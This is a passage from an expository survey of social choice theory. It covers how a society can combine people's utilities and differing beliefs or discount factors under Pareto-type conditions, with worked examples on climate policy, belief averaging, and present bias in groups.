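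Danan and colleagues give the example of a European climate policy. The French government thinks the probability of warming reaching 4°C under the policy is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60 per cent. The European Commission has to evaluate the policy for both. Under the earlier diversity assumption, Danan and colleagues prove that the Commission satisfies ex ante Pareto exactly when two conditions hold. First, its utility function is a weighted sum of the governments' utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Second, every distribution it finds plausible belongs to the set $P_i$ of each government with a positive weight. If both governments have positive weight, the Commission may therefore use only probabilities from 40 to 50 per cent.

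The reasoning is the same as with the book and the mug. Suppose the Commission also thought 30 per cent plausible, and that a prize that matters only to Britain could be won either through a bet that warming will reach 4°C or through a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of winning. Britain prefers the bet at every probability it finds plausible, and France doesn't mind. But at 30 per cent the bet is worse than the lottery, so the Commission can't agree that the bet is better. It has to rule out 30 per cent because Britain does.

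This is some progress, since France and Britain no longer need identical beliefs. But the Commission ends up more certain than either government. That makes sense if each range reflects different sound evidence, but much less sense if one government is merely overconfident. If Britain insisted on exactly 45 per cent, the Commission would have to use 45 per cent as well or ignore Britain, however unsure the French were. And if France's range ran only from 10 to 30 per cent, the two governments would have no probability in common, so the Commission would have to give one of them zero weight. When everyone has a precise belief and no two beliefs are the same, one person is again a dictator, even if society's own beliefs are allowed to be imprecise.

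### Agreeing on what is most plausible

A set of plausible distributions has a sharp edge, so that a probability of 40 per cent is fully plausible and 39 per cent isn't plausible at all. Nakamura studies people for whom plausibility fades gradually. Each person has a function $c_i$ that gives every distribution a number, which is zero for those she finds most plausible and larger for those she finds less so. She likes $f$ at least as much as $g$ if, for every distribution $p$,

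$$\sum_s p(s)u_i(f(s))+c_i(p)\ \geq\ \sum_s p(s)u_i(g(s)).$$

The number $c_i(p)$ measures how much expected loss she tolerates under the distribution $p$. She accepts a small expected loss under a distribution she finds rather implausible, but none under those she finds most plausible.

Nakamura proves that, for such preferences and utilities with no upper or lower limit, ex ante Pareto again makes society's utility function a weighted sum, with weights $a_i$, and that $c_0(p)\geq a_ic_i(p)$ for every person and every $p$. Society must find some distribution most plausible, so $c_0$ must be zero for some $p$, and $c_i$ must be zero there too for everyone with a positive weight. Society can therefore give everyone a positive weight only if they all find the same distribution most plausible, not just fairly plausible.

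Suppose that France considers 0.45 the most plausible probability of severe warming and Britain considers 0.46 the most plausible. Their tolerances for a probability $q$ are $100(q-0.45)^2$ and $100(q-0.46)^2$, so neither government rules out any probability entirely. Suppose also that the Commission sides with Britain. Consider a bet that affects only France, with a utility of $-1.09$ if warming is severe and $0.91$ if it isn't, compared with 0 for not betting. Its expected utility is $0.91-2q$. Adding France's tolerance gives $100(q-0.46)^2$, which is never negative, so France likes the bet at least as much as not betting. Britain is indifferent. But at 0.46 the bet's expected utility is $-0.01$ and the Commission's tolerance is zero, so the Commission prefers not betting. Choosing 0.455 instead would lead to similar conflicts with both governments, so a difference of one percentage point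 is enough to force the Commission to ignore one of them.

We also probably shouldn't be too alarmed, because the Commission never violates ex ante Pareto by much. At 0.455, each government has a tolerance of 0.0025. If both like one act at least as much as another, that act can be worse by at most 0.005 by the Commission's reckoning, with a weight of 1 for each government. With precise beliefs of 0.45 and 0.46 there is no such limit, because people will raise the stakes of a bet they believe in as far as they are allowed to. One could also object to the model, since Nakamura notes that these preferences can be intransitive. If we require society's own preferences to be transitive, a shared most plausible distribution is still necessary.

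Economists have also found this condition in markets. Nakamura points out that people with a related kind of preference can share resources efficiently without betting against one another only if some distribution is most plausible for all of them.

### When nobody endorses the status quo

People with imprecise beliefs often can't rank two options, and the ordinary Pareto principle doesn't account for anything they might still agree about in that case. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, compare them to voters who abstain because they aren't confident enough to judge. They propose the Pareto* principle, under which society shouldn't consider $x$ at least as good as $y$ if nobody does. When everyone has complete preferences, this only means that society must follow a unanimous strict preference, but the principle also applies when some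 or all people can't rank the two options.

In their example, Ann and Bob are politicians who have to choose between the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0, and a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and $-70$ in state B, and it gives Bob the reverse. They have the same beliefs, and both regard any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 as plausible. The expected utilities of the reform are as follows:

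| Probability of state A | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −40 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −40 |

Ann can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, because the reform is better for her if the probability is 0.8. Neither can Bob, because the reform is better for him if the probability is 0.2. By the Pareto* principle, society can't rank the status quo at least as high either. But if society gives Ann and Bob equal weight, the reform makes things worse by 40 at every probability, so society must rank the status quo at least as high as the reform.

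Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If Ann counts five times as much as Bob, we can change the reform so that she gets 6 or $-14$, a fifth of what she got before. She still can't endorse the status quo, and the weighted total is still $-40$ in both states. We can rescale the payoffs in the same way for any two positive weights. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if tastes are as diverse as before, the Pareto* principle requires either that everybody with a positive weight has the same precise belief or that one person's utility function has all the weight. So even if people share the same imprecise beliefs, only one person's utility function can have any weight.

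This is a form of spurious unanimity, as Kurata and Nakamura recognise. Ann doubts the status quo because state A might be likely, while Bob doubts it because A might be unlikely. Society seems to have less reason to follow them in a shared refusal to endorse the status quo than in a shared preference, particularly as neither endorses the reform. The theorem is better evidence against the Pareto* principle than against taking everyone's tastes into account.

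The principle causes no such trouble when people are unsure of their tastes instead. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026), everyone agrees on the probabilities, but each person has several plausible utility functions. If everyone clearly prefers some outcome to another, society can satisfy the Pareto* principle without a dictator. Society's own set of utility functions must include a weighted sum of the functions chosen for every way of choosing one from each person's set. Society can add any of Ann's utility functions to any of Bob's, but when they disagree about probabilities, it can't evaluate Ann's prospects with a probability of 0.8 and Bob's with 0.2 and still have a single belief about which state will occur.

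## Which unanimous preferences should society follow?

A society that rejects the duel needs a principle for deciding which unanimous preferences it may disregard. Giving it more flexible beliefs isn't enough, because under Nakamura's theorem the full Pareto principle still forces it to ignore some people. Most theorists have instead kept ex ante Pareto for some choices and dropped it for the rest. The restricted principle must not apply to the duel, but it should still determine how society combines people's utilities and beliefs.

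### When everyone agrees on the odds

Gilboa and colleagues, who devised the duel example, apply unanimity only where people agree about probabilities. They call an act a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Their condition, restricted Pareto, requires society to be indifferent between two such lotteries whenever everyone is. The duel isn't a lottery in this sense, so society doesn't have to go along with the two men's agreement.

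In Savage's framework, with its finely divisible events, the condition holds exactly when

$$u_0=\sum_i a_iu_i+c \quad\text{and}\quad p_0=\sum_i b_ip_i, \quad\text{with } \sum_i b_i=1.$$

The formula for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, since people agree on the odds. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition concerns only acts whose odds nobody disputes. The proof has three steps:

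1. Suppose everyone gives an event a probability of one half. Then everyone is indifferent between a bet that pays $x$ if the event happens and $y$ otherwise, and the same bet with the prizes exchanged. Society must be indifferent too. If $x$ and $y$ are outcomes that it doesn't rank equally, it must also give the event a probability of one half.
2. Suppose each person thinks $A$ and $B$ equally likely, though people may differ on how likely. Perhaps Ann gives both events 0.7 and Bob gives both 0.4. If society thought $A$ more likely than $B$, we could construct an event whose probability, for each person and for society, is halfway between that of $A$ and that of $B$ not happening. Ann and Bob would both give this event exactly one half, but society would give it more, which contradicts step 1.
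3. Society's probability of an event therefore depends only on the list of people's probabilities. Mixing two events in some proportion mixes everybody's probabilities in that proportion, society's included, so the dependence is linear.

The theorem allows zero and even negative weights. Stronger versions of the condition make the weights positive but don't determine how large they should be. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) singles out one set of weights by comparing society's preferences across profiles. Its rule puts everyone's utilities on the zero-one scale, adds them up, and takes a plain average of the beliefs. It leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all acts.

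The main condition behind this rule applies when such an indifferent person forms a preference. Suppose Bob is indifferent among all acts, and society is indifferent between acts $f$ and $g$. If Bob comes to prefer $f$ to $g$, society must do so too, provided that Bob's new beliefs and society's old ones give the same probability to each outcome of $f$ and to each outcome of $g$.

An example from Brandl shows why the proviso matters. Ann is 90 per cent sure of state 1 and Bob, after his change, is 90 per cent sure of state 2. Act $f$ gives outcome $a$ in state 1 and $b$ in state 2, while $g$ gives $c$ for certain. Ann's utilities for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 0 and 0.9, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 0.8. Ann is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, and Bob prefers $f$ by 0.9 to 0.8. Yet if both thought the two states equally likely, $f$ would be worth only 0.5 to each of them. Brandl's rule ranks $g$ above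 $f$, since the total utility of $g$ is 1.7 and that of $f$ is 1 in either state.

With this condition, each person's weight can depend only on her own preferences. A weakened form of Arrow's independence condition then makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal. But on the zero-one scale, Kate and John still count as having equal amounts at stake even if one of them cares far more about everything.

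### When the agreement rests on different evidence

A probability that everyone agrees on can still be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an example, simplified here. A machine has one of four faults. Ann, Bob and their manager all start by giving faults A, B and C a probability of 0.3 each and fault D a probability of 0.1. Ann then runs a test that leaves only A and D possible. Bob's test leaves only B and D, and the manager's leaves only C and D. None of them knows the others' results, so each now gives D a probability of $0.1/0.4=0.25$, even though the three results together show that the fault is D.

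One repair works unless the fault is D, and another works only if it is D. Everyone prefers the first repair and gives it the same three-in-four chance of success. If restricted Pareto covers preferences as well as indifference, the manager must choose it. But D is the only fault that fits any two of the test results, so the first repair is certain to fail. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance, and Mongin's urn with the white balls is another example. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply restricted Pareto can also see which possibilities each person has ruled out, and so has no excuse for ignoring that information.

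People can also reach the same probability through conflicting arguments. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines people who all think Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, while others believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich calls a preference based on such a belief "indirectly spurious". Restricted Pareto depends on whether people's probabilities match, not on their reasons for holding them.

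### When everyone agrees on what is good

Society could instead follow unanimous preferences only where people want the same things and disagree only about how to get them. Danan and colleagues call two acts common-taste acts if everyone has the same utilities for all their possible outcomes, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Common-taste Pareto requires society to follow unanimous preferences between such acts. If everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions with no negative weights, and every probability distribution that society finds plausible is a weighted average of distributions that people find plausible.

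This gives the European Commission more freedom than the full Pareto principle did. If France's probabilities for severe warming range from 10 to 50 per cent and Britain's from 40 to 60, the Commission may now use any probability from 10 to 60 per cent. The same is true if France's range ends at 30.

It may allow too much, because the Commission could settle on exactly 10 per cent, which Britain rules out, and disregard 45 per cent, which both governments find plausible. Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by adding their Pareto* principle, which concerns what nobody endorses, but they apply it only to common-taste acts. This restriction removes the conflicts of taste that led to dictatorship.

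Suppose a reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and $-70$ in state B, compared with 0 for the status quo. Ann thinks the probability of state A is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform breaks even at 0.7, so neither of them is confident that it is at least as good as the status quo. Common-taste Pareto would still let society adopt a probability of 0.8 and approve the reform. Under Kurata and Nakamura's condition, whenever we pick one plausible distribution from each person, society must find some weighted average of them plausible. If we pick 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, society has to include some probability between 0.3 and 0.6, which is below the break-even point.

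The same condition requires the Commission to treat every probability from 40 to 50 per cent as plausible, because we could pick any number in that range for both governments. The Commission therefore can't have a single probability of severe warming, and can't rank some policies. Ann and Bob's ranges don't overlap, so their society could use a single number, such as 0.45. It is odd that a precise belief is harder for society to have when people partly agree than when they don't agree at all.

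The most cautious rule that satisfies both conditions is to treat every weighted average of people's beliefs as plausible. The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed it for cases in which psychological biases may have distorted people's beliefs. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out, the resulting ranking is incomplete. It places one policy above another only if that policy does better under all of these beliefs, so some pairs of policies are left unranked.

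Requiring identical tastes excludes many harmless agreements. In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Billot and Qu (2021) instead have society follow a unanimous preference if it holds under every belief that society could consider reasonable. In Kurata and Nakamura's adaptation, society follows a unanimous preference if each person would still have it after adopting anyone else's beliefs. Neither duellist would want to fight if he adopted the other's forecast, so this condition also excludes the duel. The condition covers more choices than common-taste Pareto but imposes the same rule on society's utilities and beliefs.

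### Trades that a shared belief could justify

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) ask for much less. They compare two deals. In one, Ann and Bill bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 a year from now. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third. In the other, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Barry agrees to cover any loss in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 0.9 and Barry thinks it is 0.3.

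People disagree about probabilities in both deals, but only the bet depends on the disagreement. No single probability would make both Ann and Bill expect to gain. Agnes and Barry would both expect to gain at any probability of success above one sixth, since Barry stands to win $5 million or lose $1 million. So $f$ no-betting Pareto dominates $g$ if two conditions hold:

- Everyone whom the choice affects prefers $f$ to $g$, given her own beliefs.
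- There is some probability distribution under which they would all prefer $f$ to $g$ if they shared it.

Checking the second condition doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs. The condition holds exactly when, for every way of weighting the utilities of the people affected, $f$ has a higher weighted total than $g$ in at least one state. The duel fails with equal weights, because its total is negative whoever wins. The condition also excludes every trade in which people start with guaranteed amounts of money and only redistribute that money depending on which state occurs.

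The criterion removes some comparisons from the ordinary Pareto ranking and leaves the others unchanged, and it doesn't provide a rule for combining utilities and beliefs. It suits a regulator deciding which financial contracts to allow. But a government deciding whether to build nuclear power stations needs its own forecast, and for such decisions Gilboa and colleagues refer to the earlier theorem about weighted averages.

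The test's weak point is that the shared belief can be one that everybody rejects. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income. They can put it all into a project that returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want the project. It passes the test because both would expect to gain if they thought the three states equally likely. But any shared belief under which both expect to gain must give state 3 some chance, and both think state 3 is impossible. Gilboa and colleagues reply that once people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so perhaps all of them are.

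Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, adds that the shared belief must respect any probability on which everyone already agrees. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob are thinking of buying a pillow for $90. Both give a probability of 0.1 to its being a limited edition filled with goose down. In that case they will share the cost, sell it for $150 and make $30 each. Otherwise it contains polyester or ordinary feathers. If it is polyester, Bob will pay for the pillow and give Alice $10. If it is feathers, she will pay and give him $10. Alice gives polyester a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives feathers a probability of 0.8, so each expects to gain a dollar:

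$$0.1\times30+0.8\times10-0.1\times100=1.$$

If both thought the chance of goose down was 0.7, with 0.2 for feathers and 0.1 for polyester, both would still expect to gain, so the bet passes the no-betting test. But at the agreed chance of 0.1, their expected gains add up to $-75$ dollars under any shared belief, so Qu's criterion rejects the bet. It also rejects Abigail and Bart's project. The drawback is that a regulator now has to know people's beliefs and trust agreed probabilities that may come from complementary ignorance. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson raise a different worry, that the original test may be too narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities.

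### Separating utilities from beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante think it is a mistake to expect one theorem to determine both society's utilities and its beliefs. Deciding how much each person's interests should count is an ethical question, unlike estimating the chance of rain. They therefore look for odds that people agree on whatever their other beliefs.

Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 1. Ann's probability density is $2x$, so she expects a high number, and Bob's is $2(1-x)$, so he expects a low one. They disagree sharply about whether the first decimal digit is 0, since Ann gives this a probability of 0.01 and Bob gives it 0.19. For the third digit, her probability of a 0 is 0.0991 and his is 0.1009, and both probabilities approach one tenth for later digits. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this kind of reasoning to explain why people can reasonably give definite odds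 for a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

The economist Mark Machina called this almost-objective uncertainty. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to such bets. If everyone prefers one bet to another by some fixed margin once the digits are far enough along, society must not have the opposite preference. If there are two lotteries over outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, society meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions, with no negative weights. The condition does not restrict society's beliefs.

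The principle also avoids complementary ignorance. If Ann learns that the number is above 0.5, her probabilities for the first digit change a lot, but those for distant digits still approach one tenth. So giving people different information can't create misleading agreements about distant digits.

The bets can guide social policy even though nobody makes them, because their only purpose is to show how society trades off one person's utility against another's. Society can then use the same weights to judge a bridge or a vaccine. The argument is limited more seriously by its assumption that people spread their probabilities smoothly. Someone who is certain that the number is exactly 0.5 won't agree with Ann and Bob about the later digits, however far we go.

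Society still needs a belief about the bridge. To supply one, Pivato and Tchouante use another condition, which applies only to acts with the same two possible outcomes, one of which everyone prefers. If everybody has precise beliefs, following unanimous preferences between such acts makes society's probabilities a weighted average of people's and doesn't restrict its utilities. But Pivato and Tchouante don't think averaging is always right, partly because of what happens to the average when people learn something new.

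### Averaging beliefs before and after learning

Alice and Bob's beliefs about the pillow show the problem. Alice's probabilities for polyester, goose down and ordinary feathers are $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$, and Bob's are $(0.1,0.1,0.8)$. They now learn that the pillow doesn't contain ordinary feathers. What probability should they, as a group, give to polyester?

If we average first, the group starts with $(0.45,0.1,0.45)$. We then apply Bayes' rule by removing the last possibility and rescaling the others to add up to 1, which gives polyester a probability of $0.45/0.55\approx0.82$. If we update first, Alice's probability of polyester becomes $0.8/0.9\approx0.89$ and Bob's becomes $0.1/0.2=0.5$, so the average is about 0.69.

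The two answers differ because averaging first gives Alice more influence after the news. She had given a probability of 0.9 that the pillow contained no feathers, and Bob had given only 0.2. The answer of 0.82 is an average of their updated beliefs with weights of 9/11 for Alice and 2/11 for Bob, whereas updating first keeps the weights equal.

A group that recalculates its average after each piece of news can be certain to lose money. Before the news, it will pay $0.81 for a ticket that pays a dollar if the pillow is polyester, with a refund if the pillow is feather. If it then learns that the pillow doesn't contain feathers, it will sell the ticket back for $0.70. A trader who offers these deals makes 11 cents if there are no feathers and breaks even if there are, and a small side bet on feathers would give her a profit either way.

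Dietrich solves the problem by replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one. For two people with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives Alice and Bob a starting belief of about $(0.42,0.15,0.42)$. The order no longer matters:

| Way of combining beliefs | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
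|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Geometric average | 0.74 | 0.74 |

To see why, let $b_i$ be person $i$'s weight and suppose that everyone learns that event $E$ has happened. Updating divides each person's probability of a state in $E$ by $p_i(E)$. The geometric average of the updated beliefs is therefore proportional to

$$\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i(s)}{p_i(E)}\right)^{b_i}=\frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{b_i}}{\prod_i p_i(E)^{b_i}}.$$

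The denominator on the right is the same for every state in $E$, so it disappears when we rescale.

Dietrich's theorem shows that this is the only solution under fairly weak assumptions. It concerns rules that turn every profile of expected-utility preferences into expected-utility preferences for the group. People's utilities are fixed but their beliefs can vary, as long as at least one state remains that nobody has ruled out. The theorem requires more than two states, and it imposes three conditions:

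- Dynamic rationality: if everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
- Minimal Pareto: if everyone has the same beliefs about all events, the group is indifferent between two acts whenever everyone is.
- Continuity: small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

A rule satisfies all three exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and its belief is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If utilities can vary as well, and everyone has some interests that nobody else shares, the belief weights may depend on people's utilities but not on their beliefs.

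One could defend the ordinary average by letting the group average its members' beliefs once and then update the result as a single person would. The group would then keep 0.82, and Alice's better forecast would justify her extra influence. This is consistent, but the group's belief would depend on how its members reached their current views as well as on the views themselves. Dietrich's framework rules this out because it requires the group's preferences to depend only on its members' current preferences.

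Geometric averaging also handles private information well. If only Bob learns that there are no ordinary feathers, his probability for them drops to zero, so the group's does too, and polyester again gets 0.74. In the example of the faulty machine, Ann has ruled out every fault except A and D, and Bob every fault except B and D. The geometric average gives D a probability of 1, as it should. But a dogmatist with no evidence can also rule out a possibility for the whole group. And if people's certainties conflict, as Abigail's and Bart's do, every state gets zero and the group has no belief.

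The geometric average also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If Alice and Bob distinguish only between feathers and everything else, it gives feathers a probability of 0.40 rather than 0.42, while the ordinary average gives 0.45 in both cases. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities tend to shift when they consider finer distinctions, so in practice no method of averaging is stable. That is a fair point about people, but the ordinary average adds no further instability.

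Perhaps the most awkward feature of geometric averaging is that the group's probability can differ from one that all its members share. Alice and Bob both give goose down a probability of 0.1, but their geometric average gives it 0.15. Suppose they want the same prize and can have either a ticket that wins if the pillow contains goose down or a lottery with a 12 per cent chance of winning. Both prefer the lottery, but the group prefers the ticket. This violates restricted Pareto, which is why Dietrich needed a weaker condition. He conjectures that a rule can satisfy both restricted Pareto and dynamic rationality only if one person's beliefs determine the group's.

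Whether 0.15 is a mistake depends on why Alice and Bob each assign goose down a probability of 0.1. If Alice doubts that the pillow contains goose down only because she is confident it contains polyester, and Bob only because he is confident it contains feathers, they can't both have good reasons, and the group may well be right to give goose down a higher probability than either of them does. But if both know that one pillow in ten is a limited edition filled with goose down, the group should also assign it 0.1.

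## When people discount the future differently

A group that averages its members' beliefs can contradict itself when they all learn something new. Averaging how much they discount the future causes a similar problem as time passes, even if nobody learns anything.

Let a stream $C=(c_0,c_1,c_2,\ldots)$ list the results of a decision in each period, such as a day or a year. Economists usually assume that person $i$ ranks streams by discounted utility:

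$$U_i(C)=\sum_t \delta_i^{\,t}\,u_i(c_t).$$

Her discount factor $\delta_i$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit now. A benefit two periods away gets a weight of $\delta_i^2$, and so on.

Since each further period multiplies the weight by the same factor, her preferences are time-consistent: a plan she judges best today will still seem best to her when its later steps fall due. If she prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow, she also prefers $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101 days, and she will still prefer it when the hundredth day comes. Many people are not this consistent, but the problem arises even in a group whose members all are.

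This requires only a difference in people's discount factors, and such differences are common. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which about 86 per cent of the variation in patience was between people in the same country. Even a married couple may differ, if only because one spouse can expect to live longer.

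### Two people and one stream

Suppose that Ann has a discount factor of 0.5 and Bob has one of 0.9. They share a single stream of benefits, such as the use of a garden they own together, and they value each day's benefit equally. To decide what to do, they add up their discounted utilities. The weight on each day is then the sum of Ann's weight and Bob's:

| Day | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Joint weight | Next day's joint weight as a share of this day's |
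|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.854 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.90 |

If the pair can choose between a benefit of 1 today and 1.25 tomorrow, today's is worth 2 to them and tomorrow's is worth $1.25\times1.4=1.75$, so they refuse to wait. If they can choose between 1 on day 10 and 1.25 on day 11, the joint weights are 0.350 and 0.314. The later benefit is worth $1.25\times0.314=0.393$, more than the 0.350 for the earlier one, so they plan to wait. But when day 10 comes, they add up their utilities again, counting from that day, and face the same choice as on day 0, so they abandon the plan and take the 1.

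Ann is always against waiting, since $1.25\times0.5$ is less than 1, and Bob is always in favour, since $1.25\times0.9$ is more than 1. But how much Ann cares about day 10 changes as it approaches. The last column of the table is an average of their discount factors, weighted by how much each person cares about the day. Seen from day 0, the weights are equal for day 0, but Bob has 99.7 per cent of the weight for day 10. Ann hardly cares what happens then, so the pair plan as Bob would. When day 10 arrives, she cares about it as much as he does, so the weights are equal again.

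The reversal can leave them worse off. Suppose they are due to receive 1 on day 10. Today they would give up 0.02 to receive 1.25 on day 11 instead, and on day 10 they would give up 0.1 to switch back. They would end up with 0.9 on day 10 instead of 1, in addition to losing the 0.02 they gave up today.

Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964 observed that it is hard to derive a constant discount rate for society from people whose rates differ. (A high discount rate means a low discount factor.) Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the example is typical. They assume that people have the same utility function for each period's result, and that society maximises a weighted sum of their discounted utilities. If at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight, society is present-biased, meaning that it sometimes takes a smaller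 benefit straight away over a larger one later, but plans to wait for the larger one when both are further off.

With a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on period $t$ is

$$\int_0^1 \delta^t\,d\delta=\frac{1}{t+1}.$$

The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and researchers often use it to describe individuals with poor self-control. So an economist who fits one set of preferences to a whole population's choices could find present bias even though no one in the population has it.

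### The theorem for shared streams

Ann and Bob could avoid the reversal by agreeing on a discount factor of 0.7, the average of their own, and using it for every pair of neighbouring days. They would then be as steady as either of them is alone. But they would sometimes turn down a change that both of them want. Suppose somebody offers to add 47 units of benefit today, take away 140 tomorrow and add 100 the day after:

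- Ann gains $47-0.5\times140+0.25\times100=2$.
- Bob gains $47-0.9\times140+0.81\times100=2$.
- With a discount factor of 0.7, the pair loses 2, because $47-0.7\times140+0.49\times100=-2$.

Ann likes the offer because she gets something today in exchange for a loss tomorrow. Bob likes it because he gets something on the last day in exchange for a loss on the middle day. Only somebody whose patience lies between theirs would object, and there is no such person.

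Jackson and Yariv show that every other compromise fails too. Their theorem concerns people with discounted utility preferences who face one common stream. Society has its own utility function for streams, which must be smooth (twice continuously differentiable), as must each person's $u_i$. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone likes one stream at least as much as another, so does society, and if everyone strictly prefers it, so does society.
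- Stationarity: putting the same result in front of two streams, which pushes both back by one period, doesn't change which of them society prefers.
- Separability: if two streams have the same results in some periods, those results don't affect how society compares them.

Society must then have the same discount factor as one of its members. If people who share a discount factor also share a utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, society's whole ranking is the same as one member's.

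Jackson and Yariv call stationarity and separability together "time consistency", but both are conditions on a single ranking made at one moment. They guarantee that society keeps to its plans only if it applies the same ranking afresh in every period, as Ann and Bob did. Letting people's weights change over time, as Alcalá (2016) does in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, can avoid the conclusion.

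The proof has three steps:

1. By a theorem that Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960, stationarity and separability imply that society itself maximises discounted utility, with some discount factor $\delta$ and some utility function $u$.
2. Suppose that nobody has the discount factor $\delta$. Start from a stream that is the same in every period. Add a small amount $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ in the first period, take $2\varepsilon/\delta$ from the second, and add $\varepsilon/\delta^2$ in the third. Person $i$'s gain is then roughly proportional to
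$$1-\gamma-\frac{2\delta_i}{\delta}+\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta^2}=\left(1-\frac{\delta_i}{\delta}\right)^2-\gamma.$$
The square is positive for everyone, because nobody's discount factor is $\delta$, so we can choose a positive $\gamma$ that is smaller than all the squares. Everyone gains. But for society the square is zero, so it loses, which violates unanimity. Society must therefore have somebody's discount factor, say Ann's.
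3. Suppose that society has Ann's discount factor but not her utility function. Then there is some small trade between two periods that she likes and society doesn't. Combine it with the change from step 2, this time with $\gamma=0$. That change makes practically no difference to Ann or society and benefits everyone with another discount factor. If we make the trade small enough in comparison, everyone likes the package and society rejects it, which again violates unanimity.

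The offer to Ann and Bob follows the recipe in step 2, with $\delta=0.7$ and $\gamma$ at about 0.04.

The construction needs at least three periods. With only two, society could use the average discount factor without overruling a unanimous preference. Differences in taste alone don't cause the problem either, because if everyone has the same discount factor, society can use it too and add up people's utility functions for each period.

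Disagreement about discounting closely resembles disagreement about probabilities, since we can treat periods as states and the weights on them as probabilities. People with the same tastes and different beliefs can average their beliefs, because the average of two lists of probabilities is another list of probabilities. But averaging the weights of two people who discount at different steady rates does not produce steady discounting. Ann's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and Bob's of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 average to 1, 0.7 and 0.53, whereas steady discounting at 0.7 would require 0.49 in the third period. A difference in patience alone is therefore enough to cause the conflict.

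Jackson and Yariv show that society has little choice in how it weights the periods, even if it gives up stationarity. If everyone, society included, has the same utility function for each period's result, and that function has no upper or lower limit, then unanimity forces society's weights to be a weighted sum of people's own. Society is then present-biased unless one discount factor gets all the weight.

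The word "dictator" makes the result sound worse than it is. Arrow's dictator gets his way at every profile of preferences, but here, as Pakhnin points out, the person whose ranking society follows may change when the profile does. A rule that always adopted the preferences of the member with the median discount factor would be dictatorial in this sense, though many people would find it a fair way to run a household or a club. The main objection is that such a rule gives the other members no weight in any particular decision, however much they have at stake.

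### Why the median voter loses

Majority voting need not lead to the median member's choice, even if people differ only in their patience. Duncan Black showed that majorities don't cycle when preferences are single-peaked along a line. People who differ only in patience seem to lie along a line, but the options they vote on are whole streams, which don't.

Let Carol, with a discount factor of 0.7, join Ann and Bob. They can keep their present stream or adopt one of two plans that change it over the next three days:

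| Option | Change today | Change tomorrow | Change the day after | Ann's gain | Carol's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present stream | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | +47 | −140 | +100 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Plan B | +58 | −140 | +80 | 8 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Ann and Bob vote for plan A over the present stream. Ann and Carol vote for plan B over plan A. Carol and Bob vote for the present stream over plan B, which completes a cycle. Carol has the median discount factor and likes the present stream best, but it loses to plan A because the most patient and least patient voters both prefer plan A.

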